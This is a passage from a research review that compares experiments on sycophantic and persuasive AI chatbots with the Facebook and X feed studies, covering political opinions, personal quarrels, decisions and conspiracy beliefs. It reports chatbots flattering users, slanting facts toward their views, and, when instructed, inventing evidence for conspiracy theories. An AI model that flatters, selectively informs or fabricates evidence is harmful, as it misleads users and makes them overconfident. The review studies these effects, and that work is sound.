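- Introducing chatbots has had no effect. If researchers took them away from long-time users and found no change, the users might simply have kept the opinions they had formed, and a chatbot with memory could resume where it left off.
- People's certainty stays the same, since the main measures in the Facebook experiments did not include it.
- Opinions about new or private matters are as hard to move as party loyalties. On X, opinions about current events shifted while party loyalties did not.
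- Chatbots leave political opinion where it was. If a chatbot moved users of both parties in the same direction, a measure of polarization could miss it.
- A society in which most people consult agreeable chatbots would be much like the present one. An experiment on individual users cannot detect changes that also reach the people in its control group.

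## What one agreeable conversation does to views, certainty and choices

Chatbot experiments have studied people's certainty and their private quarrels, which the 2020 Facebook experiments largely left out. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that a short talk with a sycophantic chatbot made political opinions more extreme. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had received a chatbot's approval felt more certain they were right in a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to a chatbot. Much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from differences in what each team compared its agreeable chatbot with.

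### Opinions on gun control and other political issues

In the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues, 1,083 Americans rated how much they supported gun control and how certain they were of that view. They then had a short discussion with a version of GPT-4o and answered the same questions again. As Vladimir Hedrih (2026) explained in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, the researchers divided participants among four chatbots:

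- a baseline chatbot with no special instructions
- a sycophantic chatbot with instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view
- a disagreeable chatbot with instructions to question that view and open the participant to others
- an off-topic chatbot that talked about owning dogs and cats, for the control group

A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. A third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini but had no baseline chatbot.

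People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became 2.68 percentage points more extreme in their views and 4.04 points more certain, according to Iyer (2025), *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. If the scales ran from 0 to 100, someone who supported gun control at 70 and was 60 percent certain would end up at about 73 and 64. These increases are presumably relative to people who talked to the off-topic chatbot, but Iyer names that group only when reporting that extremity fell by 2.28 points among people who talked to the disagreeable chatbot.

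The baseline chatbot did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Iyer took this as a sign that the chatbot was not sycophantic in this experiment. But it may have been mildly sycophantic without changing anyone's position. Without a confidence interval, readers can't rule out a small effect.

Accounts conflict on the effect of the disagreeable chatbots. According to the abstract of the preprint's first version, they lowered both extremity and certainty, which fits the 2.28-point decrease. According to the technology news site Futurism, they lowered neither compared with the control group. The sentence Futurism quotes as the researchers' conclusion also differs from the one in that abstract, so Futurism may have used a revised version. Alternatively, the decrease may have appeared in only one experiment. In all the accounts, the sycophantic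 chatbots increased extremity and certainty. It is unsettled whether a chatbot that argues back makes people more moderate, and the paper had not been peer reviewed by January 2026.

The sycophantic chatbots also made participants more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the conversation had been about politics. Futurism reported that the disagreeable chatbots lowered these self-ratings.

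### One-sided facts and validation

A chatbot can side with Ruth, the voter with a rent cap on her ballot, by telling her her concern for her neighbors is admirable. It can also side with her by listing cities where rent caps kept tenants in their homes and leaving out cities where landlords stopped building. Rathje and colleagues separated these two kinds of agreement in their last experiment. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts about the issue, while others only validated or disputed what the participant said.

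When the chatbots gave facts, the sycophantic ones left people with more extreme opinions than the disagreeable ones did. Iyer reported no difference between the two when they gave no facts. The researchers concluded that one-sided facts changed people's opinions, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

The test compared agreement with disagreement, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Facts in favor of a view may have made people more extreme, facts against it may have made them more moderate, or both. People also often make too much of one comparison being significant when another isn't, even though the difference between the two may be due to chance.

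Conlon and Schwardmann reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In the conversations they studied, the share of arguments that supported a participant's leaning best predicted the effect on choices. Ratings of how much the chatbot agreed with the participant were a weaker predictor, and ratings of flattery were the weakest. If both teams are right, a company that trained its chatbot to stop complimenting users would remove the most noticeable part of sycophancy but leave the more influential part, which is the choice of what to mention.

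### Personal quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit. The researchers chose disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the Reddit users. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight rounds.

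The table shows the difference that approval made, on scales from 1 to 7, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Experiment | Belief that one is in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, replies varied in tone (804 people) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, replies labeled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
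| Live chat about a real quarrel (800 people) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The live chats are the best evidence, because people were discussing something that had happened to them. They also produced the smallest effects. The percentage changes in the paper imply that people rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after the approving chatbot and 4.2 after the disapproving one. Willingness to make amends averaged about 4.4 after approval and 4.9 after disapproval, so it was slightly above the midpoint even after approval.

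People who had received approval were also less likely than those who had received disapproval to apologize or admit fault in their letters to the other person (50 percent versus 75 percent). This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the planned ones.

Neither rating changed significantly when the reply had a warm, human-like tone or when participants were told that a person had written it, even though they trusted a reply more when they thought it came from a person. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which resembles the one-sided selection of facts in the political experiments. If a man complains about his sister and the chatbot never asks why she was upset, it leaves out what is probably the best argument against him.

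These results compare people who were told they were right with people who were told they were wrong. In the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers instructed the comparison model to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. No group talked to an ordinary chatbot or went without a reply. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as quiet approval.

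If the man would have rated himself at 4.7 without talking to anyone, the live chat result is compatible with the approving chatbot raising his rating by half a point and the disapproving one lowering it by half a point. If he would have rated himself at 5.2 anyway, approval had no effect and criticism lowered his rating by a full point. The main finding would then be that a critical chatbot can make people reconsider, which is more hopeful than what most news coverage reported.

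The comparison with a critical reply is still the right one for someone who would otherwise have posted the story on Reddit and been told he was wrong.

### Decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann included a control condition with no chat. Each participant made ten of the 30 decisions. After a participant stated a leaning on a decision, the researchers randomly assigned them to go straight to the final choice, talk with the baseline chatbot, or talk with a more sycophantic version. Every participant experienced all three conditions on different decisions, and most decisions affected how much money someone received.

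Without a chat, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 SD apart. After a chat with the baseline chatbot, the gap was smaller by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth (confidence interval roughly 0.15 to 0.28, inferred from the standard error). Each side moved about 0.1 SD toward the other, even though the chatbot had given each side more arguments for its own leaning than against it.

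The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions. Using a lenient threshold (p < 0.10), the economists found a significant narrowing in ten decisions and a significant widening in one, which was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tests at that threshold, chance would produce about three significant results, so it could explain the coffee result.

The gap was almost the same with the more sycophantic chatbot as without a chat. It narrowed by an estimated 0.03 SD, with an interval from a narrowing of about 0.10 to a widening of about 0.04. So even 77 percent supporting arguments, well above what current models typically give, did not measurably polarize choices.

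The 0.22 SD estimate probably overstates the narrowing. Three of the decisions offered only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a stranger. People who lean toward cooperating usually do cooperate, so a chat that changes their choice can only move them toward the other side. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three decisions with how sure people were of the better option, the overall estimate fell to 0.13 SD. This lower estimate is safer to use, and it still indicates narrowing rather than polarization.

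### Why the chatbot brought choices together

The economists' explanation is that the chatbot told people things they had not considered, and that this outweighed its bias toward their leaning. Two participants who faced the same decision illustrate how this could work. Each was in a group of three and could put some of $3 into a shared fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.2 and split equally. Both were leaning toward contributing little. The baseline chatbot told one of them that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the giver but would benefit the group, and suggested a moderate amount as a compromise. That participant contributed $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot advised the other to trust their instincts, and that participant contributed nothing. Two conversations can't show that the chatbots caused the difference, but they are consistent with the average results.

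Some of the decisions, such as a tax calculation, had correct answers. On these, people who had talked to the baseline chatbot made errors 0.12 SD smaller than without a chat. The gap between people who leaned opposite ways also narrowed more among those who had initially misunderstood the decision (0.36 SD, compared with 0.19). This would be expected if the chatbot was supplying information, but the difference could be due to chance.

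Conlon and Schwardmann suggest several reasons why information might outweigh validation. Someone who leans toward giving more has probably overlooked reasons to give less, so hearing one of those reasons has more effect than hearing another reason to give more. A little validation may also make people more willing to listen to the rest of what the chatbot says. People may also discount a chatbot's praise, as they do the claims in an advertisement. The experiment did not test these possibilities separately.

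It does count against some other explanations. If people had recoiled from the flattery, more flattery should have narrowed the gap further, but the opposite happened. If they had only needed time to think, the more sycophantic conversations should have worked as well, since they also lasted about three minutes. If chatting had made people answer more randomly, their errors should have grown, but they didn't.

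The narrowing was larger among the 1,029 participants who used AI tools at least once a week than among the 481 who used them less often (p = 0.02). If heavy users were especially easy to flatter, one would expect the opposite. But the study did not assign people to use AI weekly, so the result does not show that experience protects anyone. Weekly users also found the conversations more useful, and people who expect good information from a chatbot may pay more attention to everything it says, including the arguments against their leaning.

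After talking to the baseline chatbot, people were 0.12 to 0.14 SD more certain that their final choice was right. Some of that added certainty was probably justified, since their answers had improved. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further while reducing errors less, which is what overconfidence would look like, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. People's final choice was not always the one they had started with, and the baseline chatbot did not make them more confident that their first leaning had been correct.

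### How the comparison group changes the answer

Newspaper readers in spring 2026 could easily have concluded that researchers disagreed about whether chatbots were dangerous. For example, Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) contrasted the findings of Cheng and colleagues with Burn-Murdoch's argument that chatbots draw people toward the mainstream.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the effect of the more sycophantic chatbot depends on the comparison group. Compared with no chat, it narrowed the gap by 0.03 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Compared with the baseline chatbot, it widened the gap by 0.18 SD (0.216 − 0.033), a highly significant difference. Without a no-chat group, researchers would have seen only the widening and could truthfully have reported that sycophancy polarizes choices.

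Both comparisons are legitimate, but for different questions. A company deciding whether to make its model more agreeable needs to compare two chatbots. Someone who wants to know whether chatbots make society more polarized needs to compare them with no chatbot, or with whatever people would otherwise have used. Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots, and the contrast is greater than in the decision experiment because their comparison chatbot actively disapproved.

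The control group in Rathje and colleagues' study had an off-topic chat, which is close to no chat at all but also gives people the same experience of talking to a machine. By this comparison, the two studies agree about ordinary chatbots, since neither team found that the baseline version polarized people.

The two studies still differ on chatbots instructed to be sycophantic, which made political opinions more extreme in one study and left the gap between choices about the same in the other. The strength of the instructions may explain some of this difference. In the decision experiment, the chatbot with the extra instruction still gave 23 percent of its arguments to the other side. Across the 30 decisions and both chatbots, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments went with about 0.011 SD less narrowing. Extrapolating that trend, the narrowing disappears when about 80 percent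 of the arguments support the user, and polarization begins above that. This threshold is only a rough guide because the trend comes from differences between decisions. A chatbot that followed an instruction to validate and affirm someone's view of gun control could well exceed the threshold.

The subject matters too. Most participants in the decision experiment had probably never thought about how to split a contest prize when the winner might have been chosen by a coin flip, so a single new argument could change their answer. On gun control, people have heard the main arguments for years, and a chatbot can supply almost unlimited further facts for either side. A one-sided selection might therefore be more effective on gun control, since little of what it left out would be new to people. This is a guess, though, and the view that political attitudes are hard to change would suggest the opposite.

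When a user describes a quarrel with their sister, the chatbot can suggest how she might have felt, but it has no independent information about what happened. If information is what outweighs flattery, the chatbot has less of it to offer here. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake. They found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions, but their moral decisions were about matters such as sharing money with a stranger, and participants had not yet done anything to feel guilty about.

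The outcomes also differ. Someone can become surer that he was right and still apologize, or become surer of a choice that is closer to the middle. The studies have conflicting results on whether positions move further apart, but in all three, people were more certain of a political opinion, of having been right in a quarrel, or of a decision about money after talking to the more agreeable chatbot.

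Researchers could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty by repeating the live chats about real quarrels with two more groups. One group would talk to an unmodified chatbot, and the other would only write down what happened. The results would show whether the approval a chatbot ordinarily gives makes people more self-righteous than they already were.

### Effect sizes beside the feed experiments

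A few minutes with a chatbot produced larger measured effects than weeks of changes to a feed.

| What changed | Duration | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | 3 months | Eight attitude measures | Less than 0.12 SD either way |
| No Facebook | 5 weeks | Affective polarization | −0.03 SD |
| X's algorithm switched on | About 7 weeks | Conservative opinions on current issues | +0.12 SD |
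| Baseline chatbot instead of no chat | About 3 minutes | Gap between choices | −0.13 to −0.22 SD |
| Approving instead of disapproving chatbot | 8 rounds | Belief that one is in the right | About +0.6 SD |
| Approving instead of disapproving chatbot | 8 rounds | Willingness to make amends | About −0.3 SD |

The last two figures are the live chat results from Cheng and colleagues, converted to standard deviations (SDs). If the two groups were equal in size, the confidence intervals imply an SD of about 1.6 points for answers about being in the right and 1.9 for answers about making amends. The 2.68-point increase in extremity that Iyer reported can't be converted this way, but it would be about 0.13 SD if extremity had an SD of 20 points.

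The gap between chatbots and feeds is smaller than the table suggests. The chatbot researchers asked people about the exact subject of the conversation as soon as it ended, while the Facebook researchers asked about broad attitudes as people went about their daily lives. For a fair comparison, they would have needed to ask Facebook users about a post they had just read. The review by Liu and colleagues showed that even brief exposure to political messages often changes opinions in experiments.

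The conditions in the quarrel experiments also differed much more than those in the Facebook experiment. People in the quarrel experiments heard either approval or disapproval of what they had done. The Facebook experiment only reduced the share of like-minded posts, few of which were about anything the researchers later asked about. The closest equivalent for a feed would be to show some users only posts from people who agree with them and others only posts from critics.

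The direction of the effects is more informative than their size. The feed experiments found little polarization, with most estimates close to zero. The decision experiment found an easily measurable effect in the opposite direction from the forecast. People were evidently paying attention to the chatbot, so indifference can't explain why it didn't polarize them.

### What researchers had predicted

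Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to forecast their results. They recruited the researchers through the mailing lists of professional groups in experimental economics, the psychology of decisions and human-computer interaction. The respondents read short descriptions of the 30 decisions and learned that the chatbot resembled ChatGPT. Of the respondents, 84.7 percent correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic.

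The economists then asked how the conversations would affect people's choices if the chatbot was sycophantic. Of the 249 respondents, 82.3 percent predicted that choices would become more polarized. Only 10 percent predicted that the gap between people's choices would narrow by at least 0.13 SD, the safer estimate of the narrowing that occurred. Senior researchers were no more accurate than junior ones, and computer scientists were about as accurate as economists.

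Almost three quarters of the respondents who predicted a narrowing did so because they thought sycophancy would backfire, so that a more sycophantic chatbot would bring people closer together. The data contradict that explanation. Only six respondents predicted both that the sycophantic chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy itself would tend to widen it.

The survey has limits as a test of expert judgment. The question defined sycophancy and asked respondents to assume the chatbot was sycophantic, which may have led some to picture one that does little except agree, though more than a third of the real chatbot's arguments supported the other side. People with strong views on sycophancy may also have been more likely to answer. The forecasts covered decisions about money, policy and probability, so even if the experts were wrong about those, they could still be right to worry about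 quarrels or conspiracy theories.

The experts made the same assumption that Pariser made about filter bubbles, that what a system shows its users will change their views. Pariser saw different search results on two computers and expected citizens to grow apart. The experts saw a chatbot that favored its user's side and expected the user to move further toward that side. Rathje and colleagues made a similar prediction about their baseline chatbot, and it was also wrong.

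The forecasts were wrong for different reasons, though. Feeds were less one-sided than people had feared, and changing them had little measurable effect on polarization. The experts who answered the survey were right that the chatbot would be one-sided, and most were right that sycophancy pushes people apart. But they mistakenly treated the bias as if it were the whole conversation. Most chatbot users are asking for help with something, and an answer slanted toward them can still contain a fact that changes their mind.

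The comparison with social media is also a reason not to rely too heavily on reassuring results. The Facebook results did not show that feed algorithms affect political opinions, but a later experiment that switched on X's algorithmic feed found that it did. The evidence that ordinary chatbots bring people's choices closer together comes mainly from one experiment, which used three-minute conversations on subjects most people do not feel strongly about.

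## How a conversation influences people differently from a feed

The feed experiments changed which of other people's posts a user saw. Some differences between a feed and a chatbot conversation make the forecast about agreeable AI more plausible, and others make it less plausible. Much of the relevant evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told chatbots to change people's minds. Those results apply only partly to a sycophantic chatbot, which tells people what they already think.

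### How far a conversation can move people

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it in their own words, along with the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group chatted with it about unrelated subjects. Belief fell by about 20 percent, although psychologists have often treated conspiracy beliefs as nearly immune to evidence. The researchers found no measurable fading of the effect after two months. Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, reported that most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

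Conversations with AI also changed political opinions, but much of the change faded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 language models told to argue for a set position. On average, a conversation raised agreement with that position by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the change.

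Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for longer. They compared chatbots with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters researched the issues for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000, but the chatbots still moved people 4.6 points further. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

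The effect on behavior faded too. People who talked to a fundraising chatbot gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else. Professional fundraisers raised an extra 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

It isn't clear why the change in conspiracy beliefs lasted so much better. People may keep hearing new arguments about taxes and immigration but rarely hear anything more about a theory they have come to doubt.

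Short conversations have also moved opinions that looked fixed. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. A sustained argument can apparently change, at least briefly, even attitudes that the Facebook experiments barely changed.

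### An answer to the user's own claim

A feed can only show people posts that somebody has already written, while a chatbot can write a reply to what a person has just told it. If Ruth says she supports a rent cap because her neighbors can't afford another increase, the chatbot can write about her neighbors. This would probably make a chatbot more influential than a feed.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand thought earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had failed partly because the corrections did not address each believer's own evidence, so their experiment used rebuttals tailored to each person. But they did not compare these with generic rebuttals, so their results don't show how much the tailoring contributed.

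The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to testing this difference. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 percent. Length may explain part of the advantage, because people read far more than 200 words in a nine-minute conversation.

The researchers also tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it has information about the person. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than 1 point. A stored profile can make a chatbot more agreeable, as in Jain's experiment, but it seems to make the chatbot's arguments only slightly more convincing.

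### Several minutes on one question

Someone scrolling through a feed may spend a few seconds on a political post before moving on to something unrelated. In the persuasion experiments, people spent the whole conversation on one issue. The British participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average.

A longer exchange leaves room for more information, which seems to be what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

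In the 2026 experiments, the chatbots' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the chatbots to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. With these limits, the chatbots were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

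The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

These results make the forecast more plausible. A friend who agrees with Ruth may know one or two facts about rent caps, while a chatbot can list a dozen that support her. The results also fit the experiment in which one-sided facts, but not validation alone, appeared to affect how extreme people's opinions were.

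But a chatbot can also use the extra space to explain the other side. Even the brief answers in the decision experiment brought people's choices closer together. Longer answers might strengthen either that effect or the slant toward the user, and the experiment cannot show which.

Outside an experiment, many people may not want a long political discussion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in both studies that the conditions that made chatbots persuasive may be hard to reproduce when nobody is paying the participants.

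### Replies to objections

Unlike a post, a chatbot can respond when a reader thinks of a counterexample. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of people who had at first opposed a position supported it after talking to a chatbot. The figure for human persuaders ranged from 24 to 34 percent, depending on the group.

These numbers don't show that answering objections was what changed people's minds. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) described experiments in which a chatbot presented the same opposing facts in different styles, including one where it asked reflective questions instead of debating. People moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points whichever style it used. The slowed chatbots in the debating experiments also lost their advantage, even though they could still reply to objections.

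The prediction depends largely on whether the chatbot keeps to the evidence when a user disagrees. If it does, it can answer the user's objections and moderate an extreme view. There is little sign that this usually backfires. Velez and Liu noted in *Confronting Core Issues* that recent studies have rarely found people becoming more confident in their views after hearing opposing arguments on hot-button issues.

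A sycophantic chatbot may instead concede when the user objects. Suppose it suggests to the man who quarreled with his sister that she might have been exhausted. He replies that she always has an excuse, and the chatbot agrees. Hearing the chatbot raise her side and then drop it could leave him more certain than if it had never mentioned it. This is speculation, because the chatbots in the persuasion experiments were told to persuade people, not to concede.

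### A source that seems impartial

People who know that a newspaper leans left can discount what they read in it, but they may not think of a chatbot as having a political leaning. CJR quoted a Northwestern University researcher who had interviewed 20 people about AI and news. All of them preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased.

A reputation for impartiality could help a chatbot moderate its users' views. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people read the same arguments against their own position. Those who believed AI had written the arguments were more receptive than those who believed a person had.

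People who are more receptive don't necessarily change their minds. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* described an experiment in which all participants discussed a false or unsupported belief with GPT-4o. Some thought they were talking to ChatGPT, some to a human expert and some to a layperson. The conversations reduced certainty by about the same amount in all three groups. In the debating experiments, nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the chatbots were still more persuasive. So a chatbot's influence doesn't come mainly from a reputation for impartiality.

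Bias in a chatbot's answers might matter more when the chatbot agrees with the user, because people have less reason to look for it in an answer they like. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against it. About 27 percent of its checkable claims in favor of the theories were clearly false, compared with 12 percent of its claims against them. Participants still rated the chatbot as about equally biased whichever side it argued, and those who heard it support the theory found it more collaborative and its arguments stronger.

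The quarrel experiments are evidence against a large effect, though, since approval worked about as well when people thought it came from a person.

### A private conversation

When someone posts a false claim on Facebook, a friend may correct it in the comments. Nobody else sees what a chatbot tells its user, so if the chatbot endorses a false claim, the user may not hear a correction until he repeats the claim to someone.

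Corrections can work well when people receive them. After a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment. Few people outside an experiment would receive such an immediate and thorough correction.

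The researchers published one participant's conversation as an illustration. The person began 49 percent confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behavior. Their confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o supported the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10 percent after the correction. Most participants changed much less, but the case shows how much a private conversation can shift someone's beliefs before anyone else responds.

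The privacy of a chatbot conversation may also limit polarization. A chatbot can supply the one-sided arguments that Sunstein worried about, but its user has no group to impress and can back down without embarrassment.

People may not spread what they conclude in private, either. In the conspiracy experiments, participants also wrote mock social media posts. Those who heard the case for a theory became more convinced of it, but their posts changed little. The posts improved greatly when participants heard the case against the theory.

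### No rival group

If hostility rather than agreement made X users colder toward the other party, a chatbot that agrees with Ruth about rent may do little to change how she feels about her opponents. The conversation is about her reasons, and she may never hear about the people who disagree.

In their commentary *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel (2026) argue that chatbot flattery will leave users more convinced that people on the other side are stupid and wicked. They cite evidence that chatbots flatter users and that social media ranking amplifies outrage, but none that chatbot flattery creates contempt for political opponents. It could create such contempt if a user complains about the other party and the chatbot joins in.

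A private quarrel always has an opponent. When a chatbot tells the man that he was right, it implies that his sister was wrong, even if it never says anything unkind about her. The lack of a rival group therefore makes the political forecast less plausible, but not the forecast about personal disputes.

### From persuasion to agreement

The 9 or 13 points by which chatbots moved opinions don't measure the effect of sycophancy. Rosen-Birch made a similar objection in UnHerd to Burn-Murdoch's use of persuasion research. Brady and Finkel raised it about the encouraging finding that chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs, pointing out that those chatbots were designed to challenge people.

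Chatbots can have some influence without being told to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people made choices about US defense spending. Those who talked to a chatbot that framed the issue in terms of particular values changed their choices more than those who talked to a neutral one. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) reported that even summaries of historical events that chatbots wrote in response to simple queries shifted political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) added that this could happen when the summaries were accurate.

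An agreeable chatbot often has little room to move a user's position because the user already holds the view it supports. On a 100-point scale, someone who supports a policy at 85 can become at most 15 points more supportive, while an opponent at 20 could move by 80. In the 2025 experiments, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Because opponents have more room to move, persuasion can also reduce polarization. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that chatbots reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month.

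Beliefs have more room to move when someone is undecided. In a study by Costello and colleagues, participants' belief in conspiracy theories began at about 55 out of 100 on average. A chatbot arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and one arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. Position and certainty are the same thing on a scale that measures confidence in a claim, so supporting a half-formed suspicion can change both.

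The chatbots in that study went further than ordinary sycophancy because the researchers told them to argue for the theories and allowed them to lie. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, the increase fell to about 4.6 points. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. A chatbot that flatters its users but sticks to the truth should therefore have a smaller effect on their factual beliefs than one that makes things up.

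When people have already chosen a side, their certainty has more room to change than their position. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes how a chatbot can increase certainty by choosing examples that fit what the user already believes. Suppose someone is trying to guess the rule behind some number sequences. He suspects that the numbers must be even, but they only have to increase. Seeing that 3, 5, 9 follows the rule would show him his mistake, but a sycophantic chatbot offers 2, 4, 6 and 10, 12, 14. These fit his guess, so he becomes more certain of it without getting closer to the answer.

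In the experiment, people who used an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds. That figure is only a comparison with their own earlier confidence, which might have risen with practice anyway.

An experiment on political opinions did not find the same increase. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested 1,968 people on issues such as housing and immigration. GPT-4 was instructed to strengthen a participant's view, weaken it or discuss something nonpolitical. Attempts to weaken views lowered confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that attempts to strengthen them raised it. Sevi and Mekik apparently describe the same experiment in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, and put the loss at about 4 points.

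This conflicts with the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which sycophantic chatbots raised certainty by about 4 points. Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference. If the three groups were equal in size and the ratings had an SD of 20 points, the GPT-4 experiment would usually have detected a 4-point rise, though it could have missed a 2-point one. The instructions may matter, since "strengthen this view" could lead a chatbot to argue for it, while "validate and affirm" leads it to approve. Whether agreement makes people surer of their political opinions will remain uncertain until someone tests both instructions on the same people and issues.

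### The outcomes each field measured

Researchers studying feeds and chatbots have mostly asked about different outcomes.

| Outcome | Main feed experiments | Chatbot experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about the parties | Little change on Facebook; hostile posts had an effect on X | Not a main measure in the work on quarrels, decisions or persuasion |
| Positions on issues | Little change on Facebook; a shift to the right on X | Large shifts when told to persuade; mixed results for sycophancy |
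| Certainty | Not a main measure | Mixed results for political opinions; higher for decisions |
| Belief that one is in the right | Not a main measure | Higher after approval than after criticism |
| Willingness to make amends | Not a main measure | Lower after approval than after criticism |

Positions on issues are the only outcome that both groups of researchers have measured extensively. The feed results and the decision experiment both suggest that more agreeable content doesn't necessarily make people more extreme. The persuasion experiments suggest that the size of the feed effects may not carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot can present far more relevant argument in ten minutes than a small change to a feed does.

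The evidence about feelings toward the parties is much stronger for feeds than for chatbots. But the null results from Facebook barely help predict the last three outcomes in the table. Nyhan and colleagues could have asked participants how sure they were of their political opinions, but a question about making amends would have made little sense because the posts they removed were not about participants' own quarrels. Cheng and colleagues have the most direct evidence for that part of the forecast.

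## What repeated agreement does to a belief

Most chatbot experiments measured the effect of one conversation. The forecast also depends on that effect lasting or growing with repetition. Two groups of researchers have built mathematical models in which agreement makes people increasingly sure of something false. Trials lasting several weeks have found little sign of such growth, but they have not tested the case most relevant to the models, in which a chatbot keeps agreeing with someone about the same belief.

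### Agreement mistaken for evidence

Suppose Ruth is 60 percent sure that a rent cap would help her town. On three evenings she tells a chatbot what she thinks, and each time it agrees. How much surer she should become depends on how much more often the chatbot would agree with her if she were right than if she were wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, expresses this in odds:

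new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if she is right ÷ chance of agreement if she is wrong)

Ruth is 60 percent sure of her opinion, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If she thinks the chatbot agrees with 80 percent of correct opinions and 40 percent of incorrect ones, each agreeing answer will double her odds, because she thinks agreement is twice as likely if she is right. Three agreeing answers raise her odds from 1.5 to 3, 6 and then 12, so she becomes 75, 86 and then 92 percent sure.

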